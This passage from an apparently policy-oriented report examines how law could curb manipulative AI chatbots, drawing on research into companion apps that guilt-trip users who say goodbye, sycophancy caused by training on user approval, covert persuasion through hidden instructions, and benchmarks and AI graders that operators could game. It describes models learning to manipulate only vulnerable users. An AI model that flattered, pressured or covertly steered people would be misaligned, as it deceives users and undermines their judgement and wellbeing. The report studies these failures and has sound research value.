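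EFF was writing about digital services in general, and its distinction is harder to apply to a conversation. New York's twelve-hour limit on using what a child has confided is worded as a prohibition, but an engineer would have to redesign the assistant's memory to comply. A ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye would fit EFF's approach better, since an operator could comply in many ways.

### Voluntary measures and what happens when a company drops them

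Companies have done a good deal without a statute requiring it. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and account history, and gives a more restricted ChatGPT to those it believes are minors. It also lets users choose a "candid" personality. Meta blocks teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. Anthropic instructs Claude, in a published constitution, not to flatter users or encourage them to rely on it excessively. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person.

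Companies can fix a problem voluntarily faster than a regulator could make them. In 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users. But the company had released the update itself, and users noticed the problem before it acted.

The measures also leave gaps. Florida points out in its complaint that OpenAI does not require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. A 14-year-old who does not want supervision can therefore leave the account unlinked. Florida adds that even a linked parent receives alerts only in "limited situations".

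If a company secretly breaks a public promise, a regulator can sue it for deception, so promises about advertising have some legal force. For example, OpenAI could not legally sell influence over ChatGPT's answers while telling users that it does not. But a company can usually drop a promise going forward by announcing the change. Vague promises are also hard to enforce. It would be much easier for a regulator to prove that a company broke a promise to label ads than a promise to "support well-being".

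Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how easily voluntary protections can disappear. The company had restricted minors' use of its app. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that these limits were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The buyer might also acquire years of private conversations about users' relationships and mental health. The states asked for protections in any sale, but a buyer in a state with a design rule would have to follow it even without such a request.

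### The three test cases under existing law

The companion's plea is a difficult case for the FTC. "I'll be so lonely without you" is false, but the 30-year-old user probably knows she is talking to software, so the agency might fail to show that the plea misled her. To prove unfairness, the agency would need substantial injury, and one late night is not enough. It could argue that a small harm to very many people is substantial, which its own policy allows. The operator would answer that anyone can close the app, but that answer is weaker if the operator's data show the plea works best on its most attached users. The user could not win damages herself without an injury, and ITIF's parental controls would help only if she were a child.

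The man with the restaurant plan has lost money, but he may have no one to sue. Product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. The People-First bill refers to "any injury" but does not specify whether that includes lost savings. He would also have to prove that he would not have opened the restaurant if the assistant had been blunt. A regulator has a better case if the operator advertised the assistant as an expert. Florida's complaint quotes Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and a company may be misleading its customers if it advertises expertise but its assistant flatters them. ITIF would let the man select a blunter personality, though someone who enjoys the praise has little reason to look for that setting.

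Existing law and nearly all the proposals would treat the running shoes case the same way. The hidden payment is a deceptive omission, and the FTC would not have to show that the shoes hurt the woman's knee. A specific rule would still help by setting out what form the label must take in a spoken answer, where shading and borders are impossible.

### Whether liability comes too late

Supporters of design rules object that liability applies only after someone has been hurt and requires proof of what caused the harm. Opponents reply that design rules impose costs before anyone has shown harm. Each claim is true of only some laws.

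Damages claims do arrive late. The families in the chatbot suicide cases have to show that the conversations contributed substantially to a death that may have had several causes. Many such cases never produce a ruling. Mills counts five wrongful-death cases that settled. The settlements may have compensated the families, but they did not establish which designs are defective. Under the People-First bill, plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation.

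Under consumer protection law, regulators can act before anyone is injured, and a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice. The regulator's problem is getting evidence from the company. The DSA Observatory proposes shifting the burden of proof in European consumer law, so that once there are signs of an unfair practice, the company would have to explain it and disclose the relevant evidence. American legislators could do the same for chatbots without prescribing how they are designed.

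The prospect of liability can also lead a company to change its product before more people are hurt. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls in September. The timing suggests the suit influenced the decision, although OpenAI may already have been working on the controls. Liability puts less pressure on a small companion app company that can close before a case reaches trial.

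The burden of design rules varies just as much. A ban on flattery affects every AI tutor that praises a pupil, so legislators should want good evidence before they pass one. A rule that an assistant must disclose paid recommendations places almost no burden on honest operators. Liability has drawbacks too. Under the People-First bill, a careful operator would still pay for any injury its chatbot caused, so it might refuse to let the chatbot discuss depression at all. ITIF reports that one adolescent in eight uses chatbots for mental health advice, and some of them may have nobody else to ask.

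A design rule can also make liability work better. If a statute forbids AI companions from using guilt to keep users talking, an injured person can often rely on the breach as evidence of carelessness, instead of asking a jury to decide from scratch how a companion should respond when a user wants to leave. The injured person would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

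## How often assistants manipulate and what harm follows

Anyone who sues over a chatbot has to prove that it caused an injury, and a legislator who wants to ban a feature has reason to look for similar proof. The most informative studies randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so any later difference between the groups must come from the chatbot or from chance. Counts of how often companion chatbots plead with users don't show whether the pleas hurt anyone, and a survey may find that heavy users are unhappy only because unhappy people use chatbots more.

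### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied behavior very similar to the bedtime plea. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of chat records, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

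They then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read each reply and judged whether it was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so it is possible to build a companion that doesn't manipulate people who try to leave.

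The definition of manipulation was broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. The simulated user had no history with the companion, so the figures describe how these apps respond to new users and may not hold for someone who has used one for a year. The figures also don't establish that any operator wanted the apps to plead with users to stay.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion either wished them well or used one of five tactics, chosen at random. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

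| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the five apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the user go | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
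| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acts as if it can physically stop the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics. The headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, matches the number of messages people sent, but the time they spent rose about sixfold at most.

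Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave in three out of four. Many stayed to be polite, and one reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Exploiting people's manners to keep them in a conversation they are trying to end is a fairly clear case of manipulation.

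When an assistant begged users to stay, they became much more likely to say they would quit. Hinting that it had more to say kept them longest, yet bothered them no more than a neutral goodbye did. Competition might therefore lead operators to drop the begging and keep the hint. New York's list has a similar weakness, because "I want to say one more thing" is not obviously an emotional appeal. A process duty could require operators to measure how long users stay after saying goodbye, which would reveal both tactics.

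None of this shows lasting harm, since a plea took only 26 seconds of a stranger's time. Lasting harm would have to come from repetition, probably among people already attached to the companion, whom these experiments did not follow. However, the tactics also work without attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

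### Flattery and training on user approval

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a general assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people then using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

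OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update added a reward signal, a score used to adjust the model, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before the full release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went with the users' ratings. Relying on user approval to detect flattery tends to miss it, because people like being flattered.

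OpenAI's account of the cause is credible because the company was admitting a mistake. The account includes no figures on how often the model flattered people or what they did as a result. The episode is therefore good evidence that a training choice can unintentionally make an assistant sycophantic, but weak evidence about harm.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

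Because the users were simulated, the work shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often commercial training produces it. The GPT-4o update later confirmed part of the concern in a real product, though OpenAI's account describes general flattery and gives no sign that the model singled out vulnerable people. A company that looked only at average behaviour would probably miss such targeting.

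#### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured flattery in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When asked for advice, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models on average found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases.

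In one experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed. Those who then read flattering advice rated themselves about two points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read critical advice. They were also about a point and a half less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The effects were smaller when 800 other people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The flattering version raised their sense of being in the right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

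This is causal evidence that flattery distorts judgement, at least right after a conversation. Cheng and her colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. In the real conflicts, nobody had established that the participant was in the wrong, so some of those who felt vindicated may have been right. The researchers also compared the flattering AI with a less agreeable one, so it is unclear whether people would have done better with no advice.

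Longer exposure to sycophantic AI may affect people's relationships beyond a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week study, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of AI styles, most people picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. The lower satisfaction is a modest harm, but the evidence for it is randomised and therefore stronger than a survey of heavy users could provide.

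Nearly all of this work concerns personal relationships. The findings make it plausible that praise would push the man with the restaurant plan towards opening the restaurant, but the researchers did not test business advice, and no participants lost savings in the experiments. A legislator who justified a sycophancy rule by financial harm would be extrapolating from research on relationships.

### Whether chatbots make people dependent

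*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports one of the first large trials of dependence on chatbots. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with the chatbot speaking in a neutral or engaging voice. They also assigned some people personal topics and others impersonal topics, and let the rest choose their own. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

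The assigned chatbot versions made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. This is only an association, because loneliness could have led to the heavy use. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested warmth more precisely. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendly versions simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed personal interest in the user. Legislators in New York and California have restricted much the same behaviour for children, so the trial is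 the nearest thing to an experiment on those rules, although its participants were adults.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with people using the cold versions, those using the friendly ones felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. People first rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points.

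Kirk and colleagues were particularly concerned about people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependency. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Giving people a friendly version instead of a cold one led to one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

Yet the friendly versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after a month. The trial therefore shows that a design can create attachment, but not that the attachment did harm. It also suggests that adults would lose little if assistants were less warm, because participants found the cold versions just as helpful and liked them more over time.

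Attachment peaked with moderately friendly versions and fell when the model became effusive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer ones were friendlier, and the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A rule aimed only at extreme displays of affection would miss these moderately friendly designs.

Some evidence casts doubt on the claim that AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, people are more likely to grieve the loss of a companion than the loss of a word game.

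#### A year with Character.AI

Most trials end after a few weeks, but in *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended, at follow-up, to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves. Those who were heavily engaged a year later reported lower wellbeing, mostly explained by less time spent with other people in person.

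The links were small. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with an estimated 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. Zhang and colleagues measured later use and time with other people in the same survey, so they cannot establish which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people and therefore talk to Character.AI more. Nearly two thirds of the original group also did not return for the second survey. The results are consistent with chatbots displacing friends but do not prove it.

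#### Whether memory adds to the attachment

New York bars chatbots from using what a child confided in an earlier session, presumably because remembering it makes a chatbot seem like a friend. Researchers have so far found little evidence that memory drives attachment. In the British trial, only some models had access to earlier conversations. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend, but it mostly had no effect on attachment and had none on wellbeing.

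*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports a result similar to that of Kirk and colleagues. Over five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. Whether they felt close to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on the information it had. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information. Google sells personalised assistants, so an independent replication would be useful.

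An operator could still exploit a secret that the assistant remembers, and neither trial tested this. But the evidence suggests that limiting memory alone would do less to prevent attachment than limiting simulated emotion.

### Comfort, company and better information

In earlier research, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, largely because users feel heard. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), summarising the wider literature, also reports that companions can ease loneliness in the moment, especially for isolated people, but that heavy and emotionally dependent use can deepen it by displacing human contact. The same person can experience both effects. A widower may sleep better after an evening's conversation with a companion and still be lonelier a year later if he has stopped going out.

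In the month-long British trial, friendly versions of the AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but the lift faded over the weeks and did not improve their mental health. Participants assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics. The emotional conversations seem to have failed to help more than they did harm. Compared with people in a separate study who had used the AI only once, those who talked about politics improved a little and those who talked about their feelings stayed the same, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one study or the other.

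The benefits weaken the case for banning AI companions altogether, but they do little to justify manipulative goodbyes, because a companion can make users feel heard without begging them to stay.

### Open persuasion and covert persuasion

A persuasive assistant is not necessarily a manipulative one, but its power matters because an operator could use the same ability covertly.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in four experiments, in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations.

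On British political issues, AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. After eight hours of coaching with access to the same AI, the debaters narrowed the gap only slightly. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to AI increased the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7p.

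The AI's advantage came from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in long replies that arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Making more claims than anyone has time to check begins to look like manipulation, even if each one is presented as a reason. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

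#### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which the AI argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an everyday assistant with a hidden agenda. They built a general assistant, which 3,160 American voters first used for four weeks without any persuasion so that they would get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

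The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the hidden arguments' effect on the full attitude scale was just large enough to be statistically significant.

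The hidden arguments had less effect than the open conversation partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But even among people the hidden arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.

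Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator that pushed harder might persuade more people but would be easier to catch.

The experiment is reassuring about covert political influence through an assistant's instructions. But a determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, who used restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

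The result should not be applied to hidden advertising. The woman who asks about running shoes raises the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening. She also wants a recommendation and may have no firm view to defend. In the shopping experiment cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, most people did not notice that an assistant was steering them. Users also say goodbye often, so an AI companion has far more chances to plead with them to stay than the assistant had to mention basic income. Covert influence is probably most effective when users bring up the decision that the operator wants to change.

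### General assistants, companion apps and children

The evidence on sycophancy comes mostly from general-purpose models, while De Freitas and colleagues studied replies to users' goodbyes only in companion apps. Their finding that about a third of goodbyes drew manipulative replies therefore can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The rate also varied among companion apps, with PolyBuzz replying manipulatively to most goodbyes and Flourish to none.

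People use general assistants as well as companion products for emotional support. A third of the British adults in the survey by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Most of them had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that policy should not distinguish companion products from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the underlying technology and design features are the same. The evidence on flattery and attachment supports that view, but a legislator would want an audit of general assistants before assuming that they also use manipulative goodbyes.

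Trials of this size can also miss rare but severe harms, so finding no average effect on wellbeing is weak evidence that nobody is badly hurt. A trial with 2,000 participants would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one user in 100,000. If about half of American adults use chatbots, such a harm would still affect more than a thousand people. JCOTS notes that The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year, though such reports cannot establish how often chatbots cause a crisis or whether the person would have had one anyway.

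There is little experimental evidence on children. The main trials of goodbyes, warmth and persuasion recruited adults, although most of the new American laws protect minors. JCOTS cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues cite another in which 30% reported having serious conversations with AI instead of with people. These figures show exposure but don't measure harm. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths describe the worst outcomes but can't show how often they occur.

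Teenagers may well be more susceptible than adults, as JCOTS suggests based on what is known about their development. A tactic that makes a 42-year-old apologise to a chatbot probably affects a 13-year-old too. Researchers don't know how much larger the effect is in teenagers or whether it lasts. They cannot ethically assign children to a companion chatbot that guilt-trips them for a month, but they could give some young users of an existing app a version without the pleading, then compare their time online and sleep quality with those of other young users.

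## Whether a rule can be precise enough to test

Researchers who count manipulative replies can choose their own definition and publish it with their results. An operator has to know before release which replies the law forbids, and a regulator has to persuade a judge that a particular reply broke it. Both face some hard cases under the wording of New York's S9051B.

Two of these come from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American think tank, and Brinsa describes both. In one, a child confides in a chatbot, which replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be ordinary encouragement, such as a school counsellor might give, or prohibited flattery. Pride is also a human emotion, and the law forbids output suggesting that a chatbot has human emotions. A cautious engineer might substitute "It was a good idea to tell someone", but a strict reader could call that a personal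 opinion.

In the other case, a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law may stop the chatbot from using her earlier message to warn her. If she mentioned the allergy at nine in the evening and asks at eight the next morning, whether the chatbot can warn her depends on whether she is still in the same session, a term the law does not define. If she asks at lunchtime, more than twelve hours have passed, and the wording rules out the warning even if the session is the same.

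An engineer can already test the memory rule by mentioning an allergy in one conversation and checking whether it affects the next. The peanut problem arises because the rule produces a bad result, so the legislature would have to add an exception rather than make the rule more precise. Until it does, an operator could have its chatbot ask every child who wants advice about food whether she has any allergies. More detail would help with the flattery rule, which has a sensible aim, because two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same sentence breaks it.

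Under the text from the New York State Senate (2026), output is deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency" to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so a tester knows to imagine a trusting child. The flattery clause has no such standard, so a tester doesn't know whether to judge praise by how a child would take it, whether it is true, or how warm it sounds.

### Whether one stray reply breaks the law

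Under S9051B, a design feature is unsafe if it generates prohibited output "at any point" during an interaction. The law does not expressly require a repeated pattern, and according to Brinsa, FPF is unsure whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. An operator could argue that a very rare output is an accident and not a "design feature". The attorney general could answer that "at any point" includes accidental outputs.

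The uncertainty matters because a language model's replies vary, and testing can't guarantee that it will never flatter a child. The Business Council complained that an earlier version of the bill imposed "strict liability on non-deceptive conduct". The attorney general is unlikely to sue over one compliment, but an operator that relies on that restraint still doesn't know how much testing is enough.

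Brinsa sees a virtue in the wording of New York's rule because it applies to what a chatbot actually tells a particular child, which a company policy against flattery reveals little about. This is an advantage over a rule that an operator can satisfy with documents. A law could keep that advantage and still tolerate accidents by limiting how often prohibited replies may occur.

### Five ways to write the same rule

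Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI companions from pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. It could define the offence by the company's intent, the technique, its effect on users, how often it occurs, or a comparison with a version of the product not tuned for engagement.

| Basis of the rule | What it would forbid | Evidence needed | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Designing the companion to keep people from leaving | Internal documents, training goals, testimony from staff | Keep the aim out of writing and let training find the tactic |
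| Technique | Begging, guilt trips and other listed tactics | Transcripts | Switch to a tactic that is not on the list |
| Effect | Replies that keep people longer than they wanted to stay | An experiment or usage records | Avoid running the experiment, or attribute long sessions to lonely users |
| Rate | Pressure in more than a fixed share of replies to a goodbye | A random sample and an agreed way to grade it | Choose a lenient grader or dilute the sample |
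| Comparison | More pressure than an untuned version applies | Both versions, tested on the same conversations | Choose a comparison version that already pleads |

A rule based on intent would cover deliberate manipulation even when the tactic is new, but it would miss most sycophancy, which companies seldom plan. A rule based on technique is the easiest to enforce, but a company could comply by having its assistant stop begging users to stay and instead hint that it has more to say. In the experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, such hints kept people in the conversation longest.

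Effects are closer to what legislators care about. A regulator could randomly give some users a version that doesn't try to keep them when they say they are leaving, as De Freitas and his co-authors did, and compare how long each group stays. Time alone would be a poor measure because some people change their minds and enjoy staying longer, so the regulator could also count how often users have to repeat that they are leaving.

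The effect of a rate limit depends on which replies it counts. If users say goodbye once in every fifty replies, a companion that pleads with them to stay at every goodbye does so in only 2% of its replies. A limit of 3% of all replies would allow this, while a limit of 3% of replies to goodbyes would not. The legislature would have to specify the denominator, or operators would choose the one that gives them the lowest rate.

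A comparison can show whether commercial tuning made a companion's behavior worse without setting a general standard for how warm it should be. OpenAI could have tested its 2025 update this way by comparing the version trained on thumbs-up ratings with one trained without them. A small company that rents its model cannot retrain it, but it can run the model with and without its own system prompt. The untuned version may flatter people too, however, since ordinary training on human ratings also rewards flattery. A comparison would therefore work better for pleading than for flattery such as the praise for the restaurant plan.

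A law could also combine these approaches by listing the obvious tactics, capping how often they occur, and requiring operators to measure how long users stay after saying goodbye, to help detect new tactics.

### What DarkBench measures

Anyone who caps a rate needs a way to measure it. In the best-known attempt for language models, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote example prompts designed to provoke manipulative replies, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results. They ended up with 660 prompts in six categories:

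- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products
- **User retention:** trying to create a sense of friendship
- **Sycophancy:** bending the truth to support the user's beliefs
- **Anthropomorphisation:** suggesting that the chatbot is a person
- **Harmful generation:** producing harmful content on request
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while rewording it

Kran and colleagues gave every prompt to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and collected one reply to each. Three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then graded all 9,240 replies, including some they had written. On average, 48% of replies showed the pattern the prompt was meant to provoke, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

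The prompts were designed to elicit bad behaviour, so the 48% does not mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. The benchmark is still a useful example of how a legal test might work and what can go wrong with one.

The prompts cover less than the category names imply. The retention prompts come from users who ask for friendship or emotional support. In one, the user describes a terrible day and says they could use a friend. A grader looking for attempts at friendship may mark down a kind reply, which partly explains the category's rate of 77%. The prompts do not test what happens when a user tries to leave, so a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay when they say they are going to bed could score well. The sycophancy prompts concern conspiracy theories and pseudoscience,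 such as the claim that the Earth is flat. An assistant might reject that claim and still praise a user's plan to open a restaurant without working out the costs. The brand bias prompts come closest to testing for hidden advertising, but they are about AI companies and their chatbots. A model that ranks its maker's chatbot fairly might still favour a sponsor's running shoes.

Kran and colleagues also could not test the private system prompts that companies use in their products. Those prompts may cause a companion app to plead with users, so a regulator would need to test the finished app as well as the model.

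DarkBench's 660 prompts are public, and Kran and colleagues suggest that developers could train their models against them to remove the patterns. That may improve the models, but a good score afterwards could mean only that a model had learned to handle those prompts. A legal test would need prompts that operators had not seen.

### Attempts to manipulate and successful manipulation

DarkBench counts what models write but does not measure whether that text succeeds in manipulating anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's study of its own Gemini 3 Pro, measured both. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

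About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy. Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with some of these people, while with others they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive anyone. They then checked whether participants changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for example by giving up part of a promised bonus.

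In the policy experiments, another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini's instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only the aim. An operator that gives its assistant a sales target may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

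Yet the version that manipulated more was not reliably more persuasive. On public policy, both versions outperformed the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between them. In the investment and health experiments, explicit instructions to manipulate helped on some measures. Some tactics may have backfired, since people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to do so when it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the user's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when a person was already resisting.

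A legislature has to decide whether a rule should target attempts to manipulate or their results. Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to undermine someone's reasoning is wrong in itself, even if it fails. Attempts are also easier to measure before release, when a product has no users to harm. The EU's AI Act instead prohibits manipulation only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a company can hardly cause such harm in an ethical experiment. A rule against attempts seems more practical for protecting children, because researchers should not have to wait for a tactic to work on a child.

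The results also varied by subject and country. Gemini was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An operator whose model passes on one topic with one group of users should still have to test other topics and groups. The experiments did not cover companionship, so they don't show how the same model would respond to a lonely user.

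### Problems with graders, long conversations and test recognition

People cannot read millions of replies, so nearly any test at this scale will use a language model as the grader. To check their three graders, Kran and colleagues had people label 1,680 examples. They measured how well each model agreed with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On harmful content, every model scored at least 0.90. On sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.73, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.57 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.27.

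Gemini's simple agreement rate on sycophancy was 89%, but most replies were not sycophantic, so a grader that always answered "no" would have done about as well. A regulator should therefore ask how many of the bad replies a grader finds, and not accept an overall accuracy figure. Gemini also rated Google's models as less biased towards Google than the other two graders did. If a law requires testing without setting standards for graders, an operator could choose a grader that is lenient towards its product.

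Akbulut and colleagues validated their grader more carefully. They checked it against 5,401 human annotations and reported tactic counts only for public policy, the subject on which they had validated it. A statute could require operators to do the same. If a grader had been checked only on how an AI companion says goodbye, its results would not count as evidence about an assistant's business advice until people had checked it on business advice too.

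User complaints cannot replace a grader, because most people don't notice the manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people take part in conversations containing planted dark patterns and let them flag suspicious replies. Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. Overall, participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies, although they followed the advice in 77% of those cases. An assistant may therefore have a serious flattery problem even if its operator receives few complaints about it.

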